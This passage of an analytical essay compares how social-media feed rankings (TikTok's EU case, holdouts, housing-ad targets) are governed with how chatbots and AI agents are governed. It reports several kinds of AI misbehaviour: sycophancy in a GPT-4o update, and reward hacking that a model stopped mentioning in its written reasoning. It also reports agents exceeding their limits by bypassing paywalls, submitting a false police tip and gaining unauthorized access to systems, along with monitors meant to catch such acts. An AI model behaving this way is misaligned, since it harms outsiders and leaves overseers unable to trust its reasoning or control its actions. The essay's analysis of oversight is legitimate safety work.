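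TikTok's evidence for the lower rating included how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this count doesn't measure rabbit holes made of permitted videos. TikTok's main safeguard against those is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos. The company did not say how much repetition it allows.

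An average would also hide the problem. Suppose 2% of the videos people see are about sadness. If TikTok spread them evenly, a person who watched 200 videos would see four. If 5% of users received all of them, each of those users would see 80 out of 200, but the average and the number of removals would be the same. To detect the difference, TikTok would have to measure the longest runs of these videos and the most exposed users.

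TikTok may have had better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review found the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, whose feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, was in that group. He died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. The review does not show that the changes would have saved him.

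A control group like this is called a holdout, and it could have supplied the kind of evidence that Isola found missing from the risk assessment. But a larger group or a longer test leaves more people without the protection. A company that already has good reason to think a safeguard prevents serious harm should use a much smaller group or stop the test as soon as the result is clear.

### Why "not interested" may not work

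TikTok lets users refresh their feed or mark a video "not interested". The Commission found that refreshing helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It attributes both problems to a ranking system that prioritizes viewing time over users' stated wishes.

A weighted score shows how that could happen, though TikTok's formula is not public. Suppose the score is the predicted chance that a user will watch a video to the end, minus 0.3 times the predicted chance that the user does not want it. A sad video with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.75, and a cookery video with predictions of 0.6 and 0.05 scores about 0.59. The user gets the sad video, despite an even chance of not wanting it. If the weight rose from 0.3 to 1, the sad video would score 0.40 and the cookery video 0.55, so the user would get the cookery video.

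KPMG had found in its first audit that TikTok's options did change the recommendations. Both findings could be right, because a control may change the feed when an auditor tries it but lose its effect over the following days. Auditors would have to follow test accounts for weeks to notice this.

Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists several changes the Commission has suggested. TikTok could rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, make its controls easier to find and test its algorithm regularly. These suggestions are far more specific than anything in the audits, and they would change what the ranking optimizes for rather than how it is described.

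The changes might also have side effects. YouTube adopted watch time because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and a feed that ignored viewing time would depend more on likes and other signals that have their own flaws. In the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking posts by what users said they wanted made the timeline less angry but mostly removed criticism of the reader's own side. These risks are reasons to test the changes before imposing them on everyone, but they don't show that the present ranking is safe.

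TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distort how its platform works and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. Outsiders cannot fully judge the dispute because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Google hides its covert set of queries from its engineers for the same reason, but the Commission's secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking its work.

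### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The Commission had already made two other preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to design features it considers addictive, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations. In July it issued findings on the protection of minors.

That month, the Commission also objected to similar features on Instagram and Facebook, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). A month later, Meta agreed to limit notifications and children's daily use in its settlement with US states, which does not apply in Europe.

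The cases about addictive design treat the ranking as one of several features that may keep people in the app, so its effect is hard to isolate. If a user watches for three hours, the cause could be good recommendations, the lack of a stopping point, or both. A company could separate these effects with an experiment that switches off autoplay for some users, changes the ranking for others, and does both for a third group.

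Auditors, too, are competent to assess such features and can object to them. KPMG counted one service that received a negative opinion partly because of infinite scroll, under a rule against manipulative design. For most services, though, auditors either accepted the design or asked for better documentation.

None of the findings on TikTok's or Meta's design is final. The companies can contest the evidence, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. Enforcement has been slow. By January 2026, the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with a €120 million fine against X in December 2025. The fine was for breaches of transparency duties, not for the effects of X's ranking.

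The Commission has continued to act on other parts of the law. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (December 3, 2026) is about how people report posts on Facebook and Instagram, not how the feeds rank them.

New legislation could settle part of the argument about engagement before these cases do. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that rule. Its effect would depend heavily on the word "only", since a platform might comply by giving the answers to one survey question a tiny weight in its ranking.

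### A numeric target for housing ads

An auditor's job is easier if someone has already decided what result counts as acceptable. For example, under a 2022 settlement with the US government, an outside reviewer checks Meta's delivery of housing advertisements against a numeric target. The settlement addressed concerns about discrimination, because software that predicts who will respond to an ad can show it mostly to men or mostly to white users, even if the advertiser chooses a balanced audience.

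A reviewer can measure skew in ad delivery without understanding the model, by comparing the people who were eligible to see an ad with the people who saw it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of those who saw the ad, the gap is 8 percentage points. A target might require 90% of ads to have a gap of no more than 10 points. The reviewer could then count the ads that pass, and neither side could change the result by redefining a word such as "effective".

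The target still has to allow for chance. If the software picks an ad's 50 viewers at random from a half-female audience, the gap will exceed 10 points about 12% of the time. With 1,000 viewers, that would almost never happen. A fair rule would exclude ads with very few viewers or give them a wider limit.

The Commission could set a similar target for rabbit holes, such as a maximum share of users who see more than 20 videos on body image in any 100. It would first have to decide which videos count and how much repetition is harmful, and psychologists may disagree about both. It would also need to check the labels itself, because if TikTok's software decided which videos were about body image, the company could meet the target by labeling fewer of them.

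## Applying these practices to chatbots and AI agents

Like companies that rank feeds, companies that build chatbots change a learned system that nobody fully understands, try each change on some users first and judge it by metrics. The closest documented parallel to the failures of feed ranking is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users. AI agents that act on websites and other software are harder to govern, because one action can do serious harm before any average metric changes.

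### The update that flattered users

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The weights on likes and replies shape a feed in a similar way.

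The April update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who rate answers instead of improving the answers.

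Adding an extra signal to a chatbot's reward can make flattery an unintended objective. Suppose an honest reply to someone with a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is the main score plus w times the ratings score, the flattering reply gets the higher total once w passes 0.5.

OpenAI reviewed the update before launch with offline tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a small A/B test. The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on the offline and A/B results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong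 call".

The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. Google runs the same risk when it uses raters' scores both to train its search ranking and to evaluate it. OpenAI published no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the apparent improvement came from using ratings in both training and testing.

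The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

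OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticized that post as thin but welcomed the longer one that followed, comparing it to a good postmortem of an outage. The comparison fits the longer post's level of detail, but engineers usually notice an outage because their metrics get worse, whereas OpenAI had used its metrics to justify the launch.

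### Readable reasoning

Google's search engineers can trace a page's position to the signals that produced it, but a chatbot's answer has no comparable list of signals. Companies can write down how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. That document already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out. Reviewers could use it to decide what to look for, but not to tell whether the model complied.

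The nearest equivalent to Google's debugger is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Engineers can read it to see, for example, whether a model solved a programming task or found a way to cheat the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. But the reasoning stops being a good guide if training rewards or penalises what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its behaviour.

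*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number missing from the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. An engineer who relied on that reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks as before and might have thought the problem was shrinking.

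This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

A hand-built search signal is part of the calculation, so it affects the score as the formula states, however hard engineers tune the rest. But training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without making the same change to what the model does. A company that wants to keep reasoning readable therefore has to leave it out of the reward, even when penalizing bad reasoning would seem to help.

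It also has to measure how far a model can control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to have unusually strong control. Nobody outside Google knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

### Owners for behaviour

OpenAI had research projects on two problems close to sycophancy, mirroring (in which a model echoes the user) and emotional reliance. But this work was not part of the launch process, so sycophancy had no metric owner who could object to a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to that process.

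The owner of a sycophancy metric has a harder job than the owner of watch time, because watch time is mostly a count. Encouragement may be right for someone nervous about a job interview and dangerous for someone who plans to stop taking medication. A test for sycophancy has to include both kinds of conversation, or the model could pass by responding coldly to everyone.

Whether an agent's action counts as a mistake depends on what the user has authorized. Submitting a form, for example, may be the purpose of one task and a serious mistake in another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts mistakes by the company's Claude models into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee,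 and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The share of tasks completed, an obvious proxy metric for agents, would reward this behaviour. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks run into a paywall or another restriction. An agent that always stops completes at most 95% of the tasks. One that gets around 40 of the restrictions behaves worse but can complete 99%, much as a bug in Bing raised its revenue.

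A metric owner could correct for this by counting a justified stop as a success. Someone would then have to judge which stops were justified, since an agent could also raise the metric by giving up too easily.

### Guardrails on single actions

Guardrails on averages suit feeds because one bad post among hundreds does little harm to most people. They do not work for rare but seriously harmful actions. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 20,000 tasks would have only an 18% chance of including one such case, and a 95% chance would require about 300,000 tasks. If the company launched the agent anyway and users gave it a million tasks a day, it would do serious harm about ten times a day.

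Averages can miss rare failures like the ones Anthropic reported in July 2026. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

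The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and no others as severe.

The result is only partly reassuring. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it widened the search, so finding them again is a weak test of whether the method would catch unfamiliar ones. When Claude reviews a transcript, it may also miss the same things that another Claude model missed when it acted.

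Searching for an agent's harmful actions afterward cannot undo them, so agents also need guardrails that work before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one for the company's own testing, a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

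Using a similar classifier in a product would be harder. Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day, of which ten are seriously harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would stop nine harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company can accept that in tests, but its customers would not tolerate it for long. The company might instead ask users to confirm any action that is hard to reverse, though people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

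The simplest guardrail is to remove the access a model would need to cause harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but the company learns less about how its models behave on the real web, where customers will use them.

### Launch review

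Google can review a small spelling change in isolation, but a chatbot update replaces the model behind every answer. OpenAI's updates usually combine many adjustments that it has tested separately, and the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Reviewers could ask for versions of the combined model that each leave out one change. An update with ten changes would require ten extra models, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. But the extra versions would not have helped in April 2025 unless OpenAI had also measured sycophancy. The version without the new reward signal might have looked worse on users' ratings.

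As its main reform, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates early and give direct feedback.

This is nearly the opposite of Spotify's fixed rules. The April launch supports OpenAI's choice, since no rule can block a launch over a problem nobody has measured. But we know about the testers' doubts because that launch went wrong. OpenAI does not say how often testers felt a model was slightly off before launches that went well. If that happens often, reviewers will need a way to tell which doubts matter. For example, they could ask testers for conversations that show the problem, then check how common it is.

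A slower rollout would also have helped. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI expanded the release from the first users to everyone in two days. The company then needed about two more days to see the problem. If it had stopped at 5% of users for those two days, far fewer people would have received the flattering version.

Slow rollouts and rollbacks help less with agents, because restoring an old model, as OpenAI could, doesn't undo what an agent has already done. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't learn of this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and that no investigator had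 received it.

Anthropic says the cases of this kind it has found had minimal real-world impact. In the Philadelphia case, that was because of the website's spam filter, not anything Anthropic had done. A launch review for an agent therefore has to cover what the agent can access as well as how well it performs. Reviewers can ask which forms it can submit, whose money it can spend and who would notice a mistake.

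### Holdouts and people outside the test

Short tests give misleading results about flattery, because people may enjoy it at first and be worse off later. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company could measure that by keeping a holdout group of users on an older model.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Months of flattering conversations could therefore affect the answers a person gets even after the company switches to a better model. The company could measure this lasting effect by using the method Google used for ads and giving the same model to groups of users with different histories.

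Measuring long-term satisfaction can also miss the harm. Someone who depends on a chatbot for emotional support may be very satisfied and return every day. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. To detect the harm, a company running a holdout would have to ask those people about other things, such as whether they still talk to friends.

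Holdouts are of little use for many of the harms agents cause, because the people harmed are not in either group. The Philadelphia police were not using Claude, nor were the organizations whose fees it avoided. Feeds have a milder version of this problem with the people who write posts. With agents, the company would need to give outsiders a way to report an action, and to keep records that let it trace which agent was responsible.

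### Tests by outsiders

Most audits under the EU's Digital Services Act check procedures and documents. Outside testers of AI models have gone further by running the models. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

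That is 21% of runs, and the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This does not measure how often a released product would do the same, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. But it shows that a few dozen well-chosen tests can reveal behaviour that might appear only a handful of times in hundreds of millions of ordinary transcripts.

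The incident also shows that testing a model can do harm, since AISI's own test caused it. Auditors of feeds do not face this risk, because an accountant cannot hurt anyone by checking whether a TikTok setting works. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal gaps before the scrutiny begins. While gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first scan had missed. EY's request for fuller records of Google's risk ratings could have a similar effect, because Google would have to find the gaps in its records before handing the records over.

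### How good a precedent ranking is

There is a strong case that feeds are an early example of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. They were among the first machine-learning systems that companies optimized for the reactions of billions of people. The GPT-4o update repeated much of their history, including the use of a proxy metric that rewarded the wrong thing and the decision to give the numbers more weight than staff doubts. Chatbot developers could have learned from Facebook's experience with comments and angry reactions that what people respond to may not be good for them.

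The comparison can also mislead, in part because ranking problems often have simpler remedies. Once Facebook decided to stop rewarding angry reactions, its engineers only had to set a weight to zero. Anthropic has no such weight for persistence. It is changing Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", a more modest aim. In this case, the will to fix the problem is not enough, because companies also lack a reliable method.

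In another respect, chatbots are easier to govern than the comparison with ranking systems suggests, because engineers can change some of their behavior by editing written instructions. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic model this way, and the company says the change quickly reduced much of the harm. Engineers cannot use plain-English instructions to correct a ranking system that promotes arguments because it scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted clicks.

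The precedent from ranking systems is weakest for agents. A ranking system chooses among posts that already exist, so the worst any one choice can do is show somebody a bad post. It cannot get past a paywall or submit a form. Anthropic attributes the incidents it reported in July, and the one at AISI, partly to poor operational security. It also attributes them to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, which has no obvious counterpart in a feed, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

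Tests of agents are also harder to interpret. A feed's ranking model works the same way whether or not its output is part of an experiment, but an agent may act differently if it has been told that it is in a simulation. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined in September, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Engineers therefore cannot assume that an agent will behave the same way after launch as it did in a test, whether it behaved well or badly.
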